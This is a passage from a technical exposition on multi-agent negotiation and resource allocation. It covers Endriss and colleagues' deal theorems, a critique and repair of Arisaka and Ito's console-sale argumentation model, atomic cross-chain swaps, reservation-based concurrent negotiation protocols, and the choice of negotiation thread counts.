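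For example, agent 1 has a good that is worth 4 to it and 7 to agent 2. If agent 2 buys the good for 5.5, each gains 1.5. The combined utility of the two agents rises from 4 to 7. (The payment doesn't affect this total, since one agent pays what the other receives.)

Endriss and colleagues prove that a deal is individually rational exactly when it raises the total utility of all the agents. If every agent involved gains more than it pays, the total gain must be above zero, because the payments cancel out. Conversely, suppose a deal among n agents raises total utility by G. If each agent pays its own gain minus G/n, the payments add up to zero and every agent is better off by G/n. In the example, G is 3 and n is 2, which gives the price of 5.5.

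It follows that any sequence of individually rational deals eventually reaches an allocation with the highest possible total, a result that Tuomas Sandholm first proved for agents that exchange tasks. Each deal raises the total, and there are only finitely many allocations, so the agents must stop. They can't stop below the maximum, because moving straight to the best allocation would raise the total and would therefore be another individually rational deal. The agents can begin with any beneficial deals they find without getting stuck at a poor allocation.

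However, the agents must be able to find the deals, which is hard when three agents can divide 20 different goods in 3²⁰ ways, or about 3.5 billion. They must also avoid bluffing too much, since an agent that hides its interest to get a better price may prevent a deal that would have helped everyone.

Agents may also have too little money to make a deal. Suppose the owner of a rare console values it at $700 and a buyer with $650 values it at $900. A sale would raise the total value by $200 and is individually rational under the theorem, but the buyer can't pay for it. Endriss and colleagues acknowledge that the theory assumes unlimited money, which they call questionable for resource allocation problems.

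The theorem also assumes fixed utilities, but arguments can change them. If agent 2 buys the good for 5.5 and then learns that it is worth only 3, agent 2 may sell the good back to agent 1 for 3.5, which restores the original allocation. The theorem applies again once arguments stop changing what the goods are worth to the agents.

When side payments aren't available, Endriss and colleagues use a slightly weaker condition: a deal is *cooperatively rational* if it leaves no agent worse off and at least one better off. Any sequence of such deals ends in a Pareto optimal allocation, but not always in the one with the highest total value. For example, agent 1 won't give away a good it values at 4, even though agent 2 values that good at 7.

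A designer might also care about how well off the worst-off agent is, rather than the total. Endriss and colleagues define an *equitable* deal as one that raises the lowest utility among the agents involved, and prove that a sequence of these deals ends by making the worst-off agent as well off as possible. Suppose agent 1 has a good worth 3 to it, agent 2 has one worth 7 to it, and swapping would give them utilities of 12 and 5. The swap is equitable because the lower utility rises from 3 to 5. But agent 2 loses 2, so if it were selfish, it would refuse to swap without a payment.

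### Packages and three-way swaps

The guarantee about the total covers deals of every structure, but simple deals might be enough. In one example from Endriss and colleagues, agent 1 has two goods and agent 2 has none.

| | First good only | Second good only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to agent 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Worth to agent 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

If agent 1 sells the first good, it loses 4, because the remaining good is worth only 3 by itself. If it sells the second good, it loses 5. Agent 2 would gain only 3 from either good alone, so it can't offer enough to buy just one. But it can buy both for 7.5, which leaves each agent 0.5 better off.

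The agents need a package deal here because the goods are worth more together. When a bundle's value is the sum of its goods' values and the agents can make side payments, transfers of one good at a time always lead to the highest total value. Endriss and colleagues prove a similar result without money for agents that value each good at 0 or 1 and add up the values. An agent can give a good it values at 0 to another agent that values it at 1.

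Endriss and colleagues suggest that values of 0 and 1 may fit agents that need particular resources for a plan, including some designed by Sadri, Toni and Torroni. But half of a plan's resources may be useless without the other half. Suppose two agents each need a hammer and a nail, and one has the hammer while the other has the nail. If each item counts as 1, every allocation has a total of 2, so the agents stop trading at once. The theorem guarantees that this result is "optimal", even though neither agent can hang anything. If only a complete set counts as 1, the current total is 0, and either agent can give its item to the other without losing any value, which raises the total to 1.

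Some improvements require more than two agents. Suppose Ann has a camera, Ben has a guitar and Cleo has a tent. Ben wants Ann's camera, Cleo wants Ben's guitar, and Ann wants Cleo's tent. The table gives the value of each good to each of them, and the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its goods.

| | Camera | Guitar | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (has the camera) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Ben (has the guitar) | 5 | 2 | 1 |
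| Cleo (has the tent) | 1 | 5 | 2 |

If Ann and Ben swap, Ben gains 3 but Ann loses 1, because she likes the guitar less than her camera. If Ben and Cleo swap, Ben loses 1, and if Cleo and Ann swap, Cleo loses 1. Anyone who gives a good away for nothing loses 2. So without money, every deal between two of them leaves at least one worse off. But if Ann gives Ben the camera, Ben gives Cleo the guitar and Cleo gives Ann the tent in a single deal, each gains 3 and the total rises from 6 to 15.

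The example depends on each of them valuing their own good above the one they neither have nor want. If Ann liked the guitar as much as her camera, she could swap with Ben at no loss and then exchange the guitar for Cleo's tent. Even with the values in the table, she could accept a temporary loss in the hope of getting the tent later. Endriss and colleagues' agents judge each deal only by its immediate effect on them, so they don't plan ahead in this way.

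A small amount of money would also solve the problem. Suppose Ben has 3 units. He buys the camera from Ann for 3, Ann uses the money to buy the tent from Cleo, and Cleo uses it to buy the guitar from Ben. Both sides gain from every sale, and Ben gets his 3 units back, but the first sale can't happen unless he has the money to begin with.

Money doesn't always remove the need for a three-way deal. Suppose each agent has room for only one item, so any bundle of two or more is worth 0. Ann values only the tent, Ben values only the guitar and the camera, and Cleo values only the tent and the guitar, each at 1. Ben and Cleo already have items they want, so the total starts at 2. The three-way swap raises it to 3, and no other allocation has a total above 2. The swap is therefore the only individually rational deal, however much money the agents have.

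Endriss and colleagues prove that for any deal that doesn't split into separate deals between separate groups of agents, there are utilities and a starting allocation that make it the only way to reach the highest total. This holds even when extra goods never make a bundle worse. A protocol that allows only two agents in each deal, like those for the nail and the Peugeot, therefore can't guarantee the highest total when a third agent also holds goods.

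## A three-party sale in which one deal interrupts another

A three-way swap is a single deal, but an agent with several trading partners usually makes a separate deal with each. These negotiations can *interleave*, meaning that one interrupts another and changes the holdings that the interrupted one relied on. Arisaka and Ito designed numerical persuasion argumentation for this situation. As far as they know, it was the first theory in Dung's tradition to cover interleaved negotiations over scarce resources.

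### The shop, the buyer and the reseller

In their example, a shop has two consoles and no cash, and its price of $300 per console is not negotiable. A buyer with $650 wants one console for himself and one for his brother. A reseller with $600 has heard about both the shop and the buyer. He plans to buy consoles from the shop and sell them to the buyer for $400 each.

The buyer takes the cheapest offer. If there is only one seller, he pays whatever that seller asks. If the price is more than he has, he offers all his money. The reseller will haggle but won't go below $300.

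If nobody else visits the shop and both consoles sell, there are four possible outcomes:

1. The buyer buys both consoles from the shop.
2. The buyer buys one and then the reseller buys the other. The reseller asks for $400, the buyer has only $350 left, and they settle on $350.
3. The reseller buys one and then the buyer buys the other. They haggle as in outcome 2.
4. The reseller buys both. The buyer pays $400 for one of them and offers his last $250 for the other, which the reseller refuses.

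| Outcome | Shop | Buyer | Reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 consoles, $0 | 0 consoles, $650 | 0 consoles, $600 |
| 1 | 0 consoles, $600 | 2 consoles, $50 | 0 consoles, $600 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 consoles, $600 | 2 consoles, $0 | 0 consoles, $650 |
| 4 | 0 consoles, $600 | 1 console, $250 | 1 console, $400 |

The shop gets $600 in every outcome. If each customer could finish shopping without interruption, the result would be outcome 1 when the buyer came first and outcome 4 when the reseller came first. Outcomes 2 and 3 occur only because one customer interrupts the other. The interruption costs the buyer $50 if he came first, but it gets the buyer's brother a console if the reseller came first.

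### Quantities, conditions and handshakes

Numerical persuasion argumentation keeps Arisaka and Satoh's two forms of persuasion, inducing and converting, and adds numbers. An argument that states a quantity, such as "There is a console", is a *resource argument*, and all others are *ordinary*.

Each conversion of one resource argument into another has an amount. For example, the shop's request for payment converts 300 of the buyer's dollars into the shop's dollars. In the original theory, this conversion would make the buyer's "There is a dollar" disappear, as if he had spent everything. With an amount, it lowers his quantity from 650 to 350 and raises the shop's from 0 to 300. The amount can also refer to a current quantity, such as "all the money the buyer has".

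Any attack or persuasion can have a numerical condition, a list of equalities and "less than" comparisons. If any of these is false in the current state, the attack or persuasion has no effect. For example, "That costs a lot" might attack a price only when the price is higher than the buyer's cash. A buyer with $350 would then object to $400 but not to $300, even if he thought $300 was too much for a toy. Most argumentation systems take preferences between arguments as given. Arisaka and Ito favor numerical conditions because they show why an attack is present in one state and absent in another.

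Every argument belongs to exactly one agent. In each state, an agent works out which of its own visible arguments to accept, using complete, preferred or grounded sets that must defend against attacks from all the agents. If several sets qualify, the agent chooses one. A persuasion is *possible* if its condition holds, the arguments it needs are visible, and no agent currently accepts an argument that attacks the persuading argument.

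This rule differs in two ways from the one Mrs Y used to defend her shoulder bag. First, a refuted objection no longer blocks a persuasion, because its owner no longer accepts it. Second, everyone's objections count, whoever the persuasion is aimed at. Mr X's remark that Elma doesn't like music would now protect Mrs Y even if she had left the room before he made it. This is only odd in a family discussion, but in a market it lets a third party veto a deal between two others.

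A *handshake* ties two persuasions together. Each persuasion r has a list of partners, hs(r), and if s is in hs(r), then r is in hs(s). A persuasion with partners can take place only if exactly one of its partners takes place in the same step. It must be exactly one because some transfers have alternative partners. For example, the buyer can take the reseller's console in return for paying either the full price or a reduced price, but he shouldn't make both payments.

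*Resource safety* requires that no step bring a holding below zero. For each visible resource argument a,

n′(a) = n(a) + (total coming in) − (total going out) ≥ 0,

where n(a) is the quantity before the step and n′(a) the quantity after it. Suppose the shop has one console left and both customers reach for it. The shop would end up with 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 consoles, so only one of the purchases can go ahead. When the shop has two consoles, both purchases can happen in the same step.

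The complete transition rule is as follows:

1. Each agent chooses one of its acceptable sets.
2. Collect all the persuasions that are possible given those sets.
3. Take any non-empty selection of them that obeys the handshakes and resource safety.
4. Update the quantities. A converted ordinary argument disappears, while a converted resource argument disappears only if its quantity has reached 0. Arguments that the selection produces become visible, unless they are resource arguments with quantity 0.

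Step 3 leaves the choice open, so the negotiation can continue in different ways from the same state. *A concurrent language for modelling agents arguing on a shared argumentation space* makes a similar point about agents that edit a shared graph, where the outcome can depend on how the system synchronises their moves.

The formula for resource safety also lets an agent spend money that it receives in the same step. A reseller with $100 and one console could sell the console for $400 and buy another for $300 at the same time, since 100 + 400 − 300 = 200. A reseller with only $1 could do this too, but one with no money couldn't, because his "There is a dollar" would be invisible and the shop's request would have nothing to convert.

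### Sixteen arguments and one path through them

Arisaka and Ito write out the model for the moment after the reseller has bought his first console. Six of its sixteen arguments are resource arguments, one for each agent's consoles and one for each agent's dollars. The other ten are ordinary arguments, which the table identifies by short names.

| Agent | Argument | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Ask | Moves $300 from a customer to the shop |
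| Shop | Lowered ask | Moves all the buyer's money to the shop |
| Shop | Refusal | Attacks the buyer's request |
| Buyer | Need | Moves one console from a seller to the buyer |
| Buyer | Complaint | Attacks a seller's ask, and induces the request |
| Buyer | Request | Converts a seller's ask into that seller's lowered ask |
| Reseller | Ask | Moves $400 from the buyer to the reseller |
| Reseller | Lowered ask | Moves all the buyer's money to the reseller |
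| Reseller | Need | Moves one console from the shop to the reseller |
| Reseller | Floor | Attacks the request if the buyer has less than $300 |

Handshakes pair each payment with a delivery. Once the buyer has two consoles, they also attack his need, so he stops shopping.

The authors trace the path to outcome 3, in which the buyer takes the shop's second console and then haggles with the reseller.

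| Step | Shop | Buyer | Reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 consoles, $0 | 0 consoles, $650 | 0 consoles, $600 |
| The reseller buys from the shop | 1 console, $300 | 0 consoles, $650 | 1 console, $300 |
| The buyer buys from the shop | 0 consoles, $600 | 1 console, $350 | 1 console, $300 |
| The complaint induces the request | no change | no change | no change |
| The request converts the reseller's ask into his lowered ask | no change | no change | no change |
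| The buyer pays the reseller $350 | 0 consoles, $600 | 2 consoles, $0 | 0 consoles, $650 |

The two haggling steps change the arguments but not what each agent holds. The buyer asks for a price of $350, which is all the money he has. The reseller's floor of $300 doesn't attack this request, because $350 is above it, so the reseller lowers his price. By revealing his budget, the buyer ends up paying $50 more than the reseller would have accepted.

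### What the printed conditions allow

The table shows the path that Arisaka and Ito describe in words, but the conditions they print don't allow that path. The next table gives each condition, where m is the buyer's money.

| Relation | Printed condition | With the prices filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint attacks the reseller's ask | m is below the reseller's price, which is below the shop's price | m < 400 and 400 < 300 |
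| Complaint attacks the shop's ask | m is below the shop's price, which is below the reseller's price | m < 300 and 300 < 400 |
| Complaint induces the request | m is below both prices | m < 300 and m < 400 |
| Refusal attacks the request | none | always active |
| Floor attacks the request | m < 300 | m < 300 |

The complaint is supposed to stop the buyer from paying the reseller $400 while the shop still has a console for $300. But its attack on the reseller's ask requires $400 to be less than $300, so it never takes effect. The $400 purchase stays possible, and the paper's list of possible persuasions includes it.

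The printed conditions seem to have the price comparisons swapped. In the accompanying prose, the buyer complains to the shop if the reseller is cheaper and to the reseller if the shop is cheaper, which makes sense, but the conditions do the opposite. Swapping the comparisons back wouldn't be enough, because the attack on the reseller's ask would still require the buyer to have less than $400, so a buyer with $650 could still overpay.

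If the buyer does overpay, he has one console and $250, the reseller has $700, and the shop has one console and $300. The buyer now can't afford the shop's price, so his objection attacks the shop's ask. Since everyone's objections count, this also stops the shop from selling to the reseller, who wants the console and has plenty of money. The model ends with the console unsold in the shop, which is not one of the four outcomes.

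Haggling doesn't work either. The complaint induces the request only if the buyer's money is below both prices. The buyer's $350 is below $400, which is the only comparison the paper checks, but it is not below $300. No other amount would help, because with $300 or more the buyer never makes the request, and with less than $300 the reseller's minimum price defeats it.

Even if the buyer could make the request, the shop would block it. The model has a single request argument for both sellers, and the shop's refusal attacks it unconditionally. A persuasion must survive the accepted arguments of every agent, so the shop's argument "our price is not negotiable" also prevents the buyer from haggling with the reseller, even after the shop has sold out.

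When both consoles start in the shop, the printed conditions therefore reproduce outcomes 1 and 4 but not 2 and 3. For outcomes 2 and 3, the model stops when the reseller has a console and the buyer has $350 for it but can't bargain.

(The paper also contains some simple misprints. The list of arguments visible at the start omits the reseller's need for consoles, without which he couldn't buy a second one. One condition names a persuasion that doesn't exist where it should name the complaint's attack on the reseller's ask. And the prose tests the reseller's floor against the reseller's own money, which it gives as $350 when he has $300. None of these affects the problems above.)

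### Three repairs and how far they go

Changing three conditions makes the example work:

- The complaint attacks the reseller's ask when the shop has stock and a lower price.
- The complaint induces the request when the buyer has less money than the reseller asks.
- The shop's refusal attacks the request only while the shop has stock.

The theory can already express all of these. For example, "the shop has stock" is the condition that 0 is less than the shop's quantity of consoles. The following table lists every allocation the agents can reach from A with the repaired conditions.

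| | Shop | Buyer | Reseller | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 consoles, $0 | 0 consoles, $650 | 0 consoles, $600 | B, C or E |
| B | 1 console, $300 | 1 console, $350 | 0 consoles, $600 | D or E |
| C | 1 console, $300 | 0 consoles, $650 | 1 console, $300 | E or F |
| D | 0 consoles, $600 | 2 consoles, $50 | 0 consoles, $600 | Ends (outcome 1) |
| E | 0 consoles, $600 | 1 console, $350 | 1 console, $300 | G |
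| F | 0 consoles, $600 | 0 consoles, $650 | 2 consoles, $0 | H |
| G | 0 consoles, $600 | 2 consoles, $0 | 0 consoles, $650 | Ends (outcomes 2 and 3) |
| H | 0 consoles, $600 | 1 console, $250 | 1 console, $400 | Ends (outcome 4) |

All four outcomes appear, and no others. The move from A directly to E happens when both customers buy in the same step. The three agents can reach only eight of the 4,698,756 ways to divide two consoles and $1,250 among them, which is a good reason to work with quantities instead of a list of allocations.

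The example needs all three repairs. Without the first, the buyer can move from C to the dead end where the shop keeps a console. Without the second or the third, the agents get stuck at E. The first repair also needs its stock condition, because otherwise the complaint would attack the reseller's ask whenever the shop's price was lower, even after the shop had sold out. The buyer at F, with $650 and only one seller to choose from, could then neither pay $400 nor ask for less.

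The repairs still depend on these prices. Suppose the shop asks $500 and has a console left, the reseller asks $400, and the buyer has $350. The buyer should haggle with the reseller, but because the shop has stock, its refusal blocks his request. A more robust design would give the buyer a separate request for each seller and let the shop's refusal block only the request made to the shop. This version also produces the four outcomes with the original prices.

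Another problem is that the lowered ask is written as "all the money the buyer has" rather than as a fixed number. Suppose the reseller has just agreed to the buyer's $350, but before they trade, a fourth agent sells the buyer a game for $150. The lowered ask is now $200, which is below the reseller's limit. Nothing prevents the sale, because the floor attacks only the request, which has already taken effect. The theory was built to handle such interruptions, but the example's way of writing a price fails in this case. Letting the floor also attack the lowered ask, under the same condition, would fix this.

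The model also contains surprisingly little argument. The agents complain, ask and refuse, but none gives another a reason to change a belief. The framework does allow such reasons. In outcome 4, the buyer offers $250 for the second console and the reseller's floor defeats the request. The buyer could attack the floor by arguing, "Nobody else is going to pay you more than $250." If the reseller can't answer this, he no longer accepts the floor, the request succeeds, and he sells the console for $250. If he can reply that another customer has offered $300, the floor defeats the request again. The dispute over the disc drive follows the same pattern, but this one affects a price.

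### Why handshakes can't bind a three-way swap

A handshake works well for a purchase, which consists of a payment and a delivery, but not for three transfers that depend on each other. For example, in a three-way swap, Ann gives Ben a camera, Ben gives Cleo a guitar and Cleo gives Ann a tent. The designer wants either all three transfers to happen in one step or none to happen, but the handshake function only lets the designer choose which transfers to list as partners.

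| Partners | Can all three happen together? | What else can happen |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Any one or two of the transfers |
| Camera and guitar | Yes | Camera and guitar without the tent, or the tent alone |
| Camera and guitar, guitar and tent | No, because the guitar would have two partners | Camera and guitar, or guitar and tent |
| Every pair | No, because each would have two partners | Any two of the transfers |

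Renaming the goods gives the remaining cases. In the second row, for example, Ann can lose her camera while Cleo keeps the tent.

The proof is short. If all three transfers had partners and took place in the same step, each would have exactly one partner in that step. The three transfers would then split into pairs, which is impossible for an odd number. So if all three can happen together, at least one of them has no partners, and a transfer without partners can happen alone. (The definition doesn't forbid listing a transfer as its own partner, but such a transfer could also happen alone.)

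Having an even number of transfers does not help. Four transfers can form two pairs, but either pair can then go ahead without the other.

The same difficulty would arise in the console sale if the reseller tried to avoid holding stock. The buyer could pay him $400, he could pay the shop $300, and the shop could deliver straight to the buyer. This arrangement is sensible for a middleman, but its three transfers must succeed together. Endriss and colleagues proved that restrictions on the structure of deals can keep agents from the best allocation, so a limit of this kind matters even when every agent is honest.

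Resource safety offers a way round the problem that Arisaka and Ito don't mention. Give Ann, Ben and Cleo one dummy token each, and use ordinary handshakes to attach a payment of two tokens to each transfer:

- Ben pays Ann two tokens for the camera.
- Cleo pays Ben two tokens for the guitar.
- Ann pays Cleo two tokens for the tent.

Each agent has one token and must pay two, so none can pay without also being paid. If only the camera changes hands, Ben ends up with 1 − 2 = −1 tokens, and resource safety forbids the step. Ben can pay only if Cleo pays him in the same step, Cleo can pay only if Ann pays her, and Ann can pay only if Ben pays her. If all three trades take place together, each agent ends up with 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 token, so the step is safe. The tokens ensure that either all three trades happen or none do, but they add three fake resources and three extra transfers.

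The trick works because resource safety adds up every transfer in a step, whereas a handshake checks only two agents at a time. *On the Expressiveness of Joining* (2015) proves a related theorem about process calculi, which are formal languages for programs that run side by side and communicate. It shows that a calculus in which any number of processes can interact at once can't be encoded in one where exactly two interact at a time. The tokens are consistent with that theorem because the check on totals already covers more than two agents at once.

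A more direct solution would be to let a designer list whole bundles of transfers. The camera, guitar and tent could form one bundle, and the console could appear in two alternative bundles, one with the full payment and one with the reduced payment. Requiring all of a transfer's partners to take part would also work for the camera, guitar and tent, but it would break the console sale, because the buyer would have to make both payments for the same console.

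### Binding a swap among people who don't trust each other

The transition rule treats a step as a single event, which assumes that some system can make all the transfers at once. Herlihy (2018), in *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps*, showed how three strangers can trade without such a system. Alice has a minor cryptocurrency and wants Carol's Cadillac, Carol wants bitcoins, and Bob will trade bitcoins for Alice's currency. Each asset is recorded on a different blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can tamper with. A program on the ledger, called a contract, can hold an asset until someone meets a condition.

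The three transfers depend on one secret number that Alice makes up. She publishes a scrambled version of it, called a hash, which anyone can use to check the secret but not to work it out. The swap then proceeds in order:

1. Alice puts her currency in a contract that will pay Bob if he supplies the secret within 6Δ, where Δ is long enough for one person to publish or change a contract and another to notice.
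2. Bob sees this and puts his bitcoins in a contract that will pay Carol if she supplies the secret within 5Δ.
3. Carol sees this and puts the title to the Cadillac in a contract that will transfer it to Alice if she supplies the secret within 4Δ.
4. Alice uses the secret to claim the Cadillac, which reveals the secret to Carol. Carol uses it to claim the bitcoins, which reveals it to Bob, and Bob uses it to claim Alice's currency.

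If someone drops out while the parties are still posting the contracts, the contracts expire and everyone gets a refund. The deadlines have to be staggered because, if Carol's and Bob's claims expired together, Carol could use the secret at the last moment and leave Bob no time to collect from Alice.

Herlihy's guarantee is weaker than a simultaneous exchange would give, because a swap can end half finished. If Carol stops after Alice has claimed the Cadillac, Alice keeps the car, Bob gets his bitcoins back, and Carol has lost the car without being paid. But only the person who broke the protocol loses. The protocol extends to larger swaps if a chain of transfers leads from every participant to every other. Without such a chain, some group could receive assets from the rest without giving anything back, and the others would do better by keeping theirs.

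### Foresight, equilibrium and cooperation

In the console sale, the agents look only at the current state. Suppose the reseller has one console and $300, and is deciding whether to buy the other one. The shop will end up with $600 of the $1,250 in circulation, leaving $650 between the reseller and the buyer. If both consoles go to the buyer, the reseller can finish with at most $650, a profit of $50. He gets that by leaving the second console to the buyer, as in outcome 3. If he buys it himself, his rules lead to outcome 4, where he has $400 and a console he can't sell to the only customer. That is better than outcome 3 only if someone else would pay him more than $250 for the console. The model gives him no way to make this comparison, and his instructions are to buy as many consoles as he can afford.

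Arisaka and Ito suggest one way to give agents foresight. Their general definitions can require an acceptable set to protect its members from disappearing over the next k steps, though they set k to 0 for simplicity. A larger k would make an agent consider later moves, but I doubt this would help the reseller. The test is whether an argument might become invisible, and "There is a console" stays visible when the console is unsold. He would need to compare what the final holdings are worth to him.

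They also leave game theory for later. The model can show that the buyer might end up with two consoles and $50, but not whether he can guarantee it, or whether any agent would gain by changing its strategy. They propose to embed the theory in alternating-time temporal logic, which extends the branching-time logic that Arisaka and Satoh used for Alice's evening with statements about what a group of agents can bring about whatever the others do. Such statements require each agent to have choices of its own. The current transition rule permits any safe selection of persuasions and doesn't specify which agent decides whether the buyer or the reseller gets to the shelf first. That would have to be specified before the embedding could be used to identify an equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its strategy alone.

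Cooperation is the other item on their list. The agents in the example pursue separate aims and never form a joint plan. The buyer can't ask the shop to favour him because he wants both consoles, and he and the reseller can't agree in advance on how to share the $650. Later systems have not filled this gap. *ArgRE* has its agents negotiate in pairs and leaves joint sessions of three or more to future work, although the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of agents. Its pairwise protocol always produces graphs without cycles, so deadlocks like the one between Ann's and Ben's claims to the last console never arise on their own.

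## Reserving, cancelling and over-committing in parallel negotiations

In the console sale, a buyer who reached the shop first could still lose the second console to the reseller because nobody was holding it for him. Agents that only exchange offers have the same problem, which their designers usually deal with by adding steps between an agreement on price and a binding sale.

*Concurrent bilateral negotiation for open e-markets* (Alrayes, Kafalı and Stathis, 2017) uses the example of Bob, who wants a second-hand laptop for between 700 and 900. He is negotiating with Alice, who asks 950, and Tom, who asks 800. Under the standard alternating-offers rules, an agent can only make an offer, accept or reject, and acceptance is final. If a third seller, John, joins the market just as Bob is about to accept Tom's price, Bob must either buy without hearing from John or keep looking and risk losing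 Tom's laptop. Bob might also accept Tom's offer at the same moment that John accepts one of Bob's, and end up buying two laptops.

### Steps between an offer and a sale

Alrayes and colleagues extend the rules so that Bob can hold one deal while he looks for another.

| Step | Who can take it | Effect | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to reserve | Buyer | Asks a seller to hold the current price | The buyer can keep looking without giving up the deal |
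| Reserve | Seller | Agrees to hold it | The seller has no obligation until it agrees |
| Cancel | Either | Ends a reservation for a penalty | The other side receives compensation |
| Confirm | Buyer | Makes a seller's acceptance binding | Two sellers can accept at once without the buyer having to buy from both |
| Accept | Either | Completes the sale if the buyer accepts, but needs confirmation if the seller does | The buyer always makes the final commitment |
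| Exit | Either | Ends the talks | Neither side has to stay in talks that are going nowhere |

Sellers can't request reservations, because Alrayes and colleagues assume that they have plenty of identical items.

The strength of a reservation depends on the penalty for cancelling it, which was 10% of the reserved price in the experiments. If Bob reserves Tom's laptop at 800, cancelling costs him 80, so he saves money by switching to John only if John's price is below 720. Tom would owe Bob the same 80 for cancelling. If Tom has only one laptop, he gains by cancelling only if another buyer offers more than 880.

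In *New Mechanism for Multiagent Extensible Negotiations* (Aknine, 2014), the buyer's agent and the supplier can both withdraw without penalty while they explore. Once the buyer's agent accepts a proposal, the supplier names a period for which it will hold the offer. The buyer's agent can still withdraw without penalty until the period ends, but the supplier incurs a penalty if it withdraws at all. This favours the buyer, who can keep the offer open without being bound by it, though the expiry date limits how long the supplier must wait. Alrayes and colleagues' reservations have no expiry date of their own.

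### Strategies that use reservations

Alrayes and colleagues also wrote a strategy for the buyer, called CONAN, which calculates each offer as

offer = initial price + c × (reservation price − initial price),

where c is a concession rate between 0 and 1. The rate depends on the market, including the number of sellers and rival buyers, and on the agent's own situation, including the time left and how eager its user is. Once CONAN has a reservation, it offers other sellers a concession rate of only 0.9 times the one in the reserved deal.

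Oddly, this rule can lead a buyer to make an offer that it won't honour. Suppose Bob starts at 700, has a limit of 900 and has reserved a laptop at 800. His concession rate in that deal is 0.5, so he offers John 700 + 0.45 × 200 = 790. If John accepts, Bob would save 10 by switching but pay a penalty of 80, so under CONAN's own rules he shouldn't switch. Because John's acceptance needs Bob's confirmation, Bob can decline without paying a penalty.

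In 8,100 simulated runs, CONAN achieved higher average utility than an earlier strategy by Williams and colleagues and reached agreement more often. In a second experiment, Alrayes and colleagues gave several older strategies the same rules for reserving and cancelling, and CONAN still outperformed them. They didn't test CONAN with reserving turned off, so the experiments don't measure how much reserving contributed.

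Bagga, Paoletti and colleagues (2020), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Concurrent Bilateral Negotiation*, trained a neural network to negotiate under the same protocol. The network first learned to imitate CONAN from 500 simulated runs, then trained for another 500 with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network towards choices that earn rewards. Better deals earned larger rewards, and the network lost a point if it failed to reach a deal or offered more than a seller was already asking. The table shows results against sellers that concede quickly, when the buyer's and sellers' price ranges overlapped by 60%.

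| Buyer | Average utility of a deal | Success rate | Average time to a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONAN | 0.27 | 81% | 173 seconds |
| Network after imitation only | 0.27 | 81% | 174 seconds |
| Network after imitation and practice | 0.29 | 87% | 68 seconds |
| Network after practice only | −0.38 | 65% | 0.8 seconds |

A negative utility means that the buyer paid more than its reservation price. The network learned to buy almost at once and overpay when it had no strategy to imitate. Practice mainly made the network faster and more reliable if it did have a strategy to imitate. Its utility rose from 0.27 to 0.29, which is less than the variation that Bagga and colleagues report around each figure.

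Practice also helped the network adapt to new sellers. A network that had only imitated CONAN against sellers who copy the buyer's concessions succeeded 71% of the time against quick conceders. The version that also practised, including 500 runs against quick conceders, reached 87%. The results were less consistent when the network started by imitating Williams and colleagues' strategy, and in some markets it closed fewer deals than that strategy did. The network had no option to cancel, so the experiments don't show whether it could learn when to break a reservation.

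### How one deal affects the value of another

Bob needs only one laptop, but other buyers need several deals that fit together. *A Survey on One-To-Many Negotiation* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2025) classifies 22 papers by how the outcomes of an agent's negotiations depend on each other.

Florijn and colleagues first distinguish agents that need a single deal from agents that can combine several. The papers divide about equally between the two. Some agents that combine deals can score each deal separately, then add up the scores or take the highest. Florijn and colleagues call this a *local* utility function, and it lets a designer reuse ordinary two-party strategies. With a *global* function, only a complete set of deals has a value. For example, someone making smoothies from equal amounts of strawberries, bananas and pears can't say what five more pears are worth without knowing how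 much of the other fruit they will get.

Many global functions also have *validity constraints*, which make some combinations worthless. A constraint can be a budget, a ratio between quantities or a list of items that the agent must have. Florijn and colleagues point out two patterns that make the search easier:

- *Monotonic invalidity*: once a set of deals is invalid, adding more deals can't fix it. The console buyer's budget works this way. If he agrees to pay $300 and $400 with only $650, no further purchase will help.
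- *Monotonic validity*: once a set of deals is valid, adding more deals can't spoil it. An agent that needs a hammer and a nail still has both if it also buys a screwdriver.

Cancellation is especially useful in the second case, because the agent can first secure everything it needs and then look for cheaper replacements. Florijn and colleagues found that all the papers of this type allow cancellation, with a penalty to offset the buyer's advantage. Across the whole survey, about 40% of protocols allow agents to cancel deals and a third require confirmation. Only the protocol by Alrayes and colleagues and later work based on it include requests to reserve.

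### How many sellers to approach

An agent must also decide how many negotiations to start. Xu and Zhu (2026), in *Parallelism or Concession?*, study an online platform that has accepted a customer's order and must find a seller. The delivery deadline leaves time for only one round of talks, so the platform must start all its negotiations, or *threads*, before it knows how any of them will end. It chooses the number of threads, m, and a price cap, b, the most that any of its negotiating agents may pay.

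Each seller has a private minimum price and accepts if the cap is at least that high. Let q be the probability that a seller accepts. Xu and Zhu assume that the sellers' minimum prices are independent, so all m sellers refuse with probability (1 − q)ᵐ. The probability of at least one agreement is therefore

S = 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

On average, mq sellers accept. The platform can use only one agreement, so the average number of surplus agreements is mq − S. Let V be the value of fulfilling the order, L the loss from failing to fulfil it, κ the cost of each thread and δ the cost of each surplus agreement. The expected profit is

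Π = (V − b)S − L(1 − S) − κm − δ(mq − S).

The first term is the gain when the platform finds a seller, and the second is the loss when it doesn't. The other two are the costs of negotiating and over-committing. The formula assumes that the platform pays the full cap, which is cautious, since bargaining may end at a lower price.

Suppose an order is worth $100, failure costs $20, each thread costs $1 and each surplus agreement costs $5. Sellers' minimum prices are spread evenly between $50 and $100, so q = (b − 50)/50. With one thread there are no surplus agreements, S equals q, and the formula becomes

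Π = 70q − 50q² − 21.

This is highest at q = 0.7, which means a cap of $85 and a profit of $3.50.

If the platform keeps the $85 cap, a second thread raises the profit to $7.40, but a third lowers it to about $5.40. At a cap of about $71, three threads earn about $14.20 but a single thread would lose about $0.50, so the platform needs to choose the cap and the number of threads together.

### Why more threads justify a lower cap

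Raising the platform's cap from $85 to $86 makes each seller 2 percentage points more likely to accept. With one thread, the platform pays an extra dollar in 70% of orders, which costs an average of $0.70 per order. It also saves 2% of orders from failure. Each saved order is worth $35, the $15 profit plus the $20 loss avoided, so the average gain is also $0.70 per order. The cost and the gain cancel out, as they should at the best cap.

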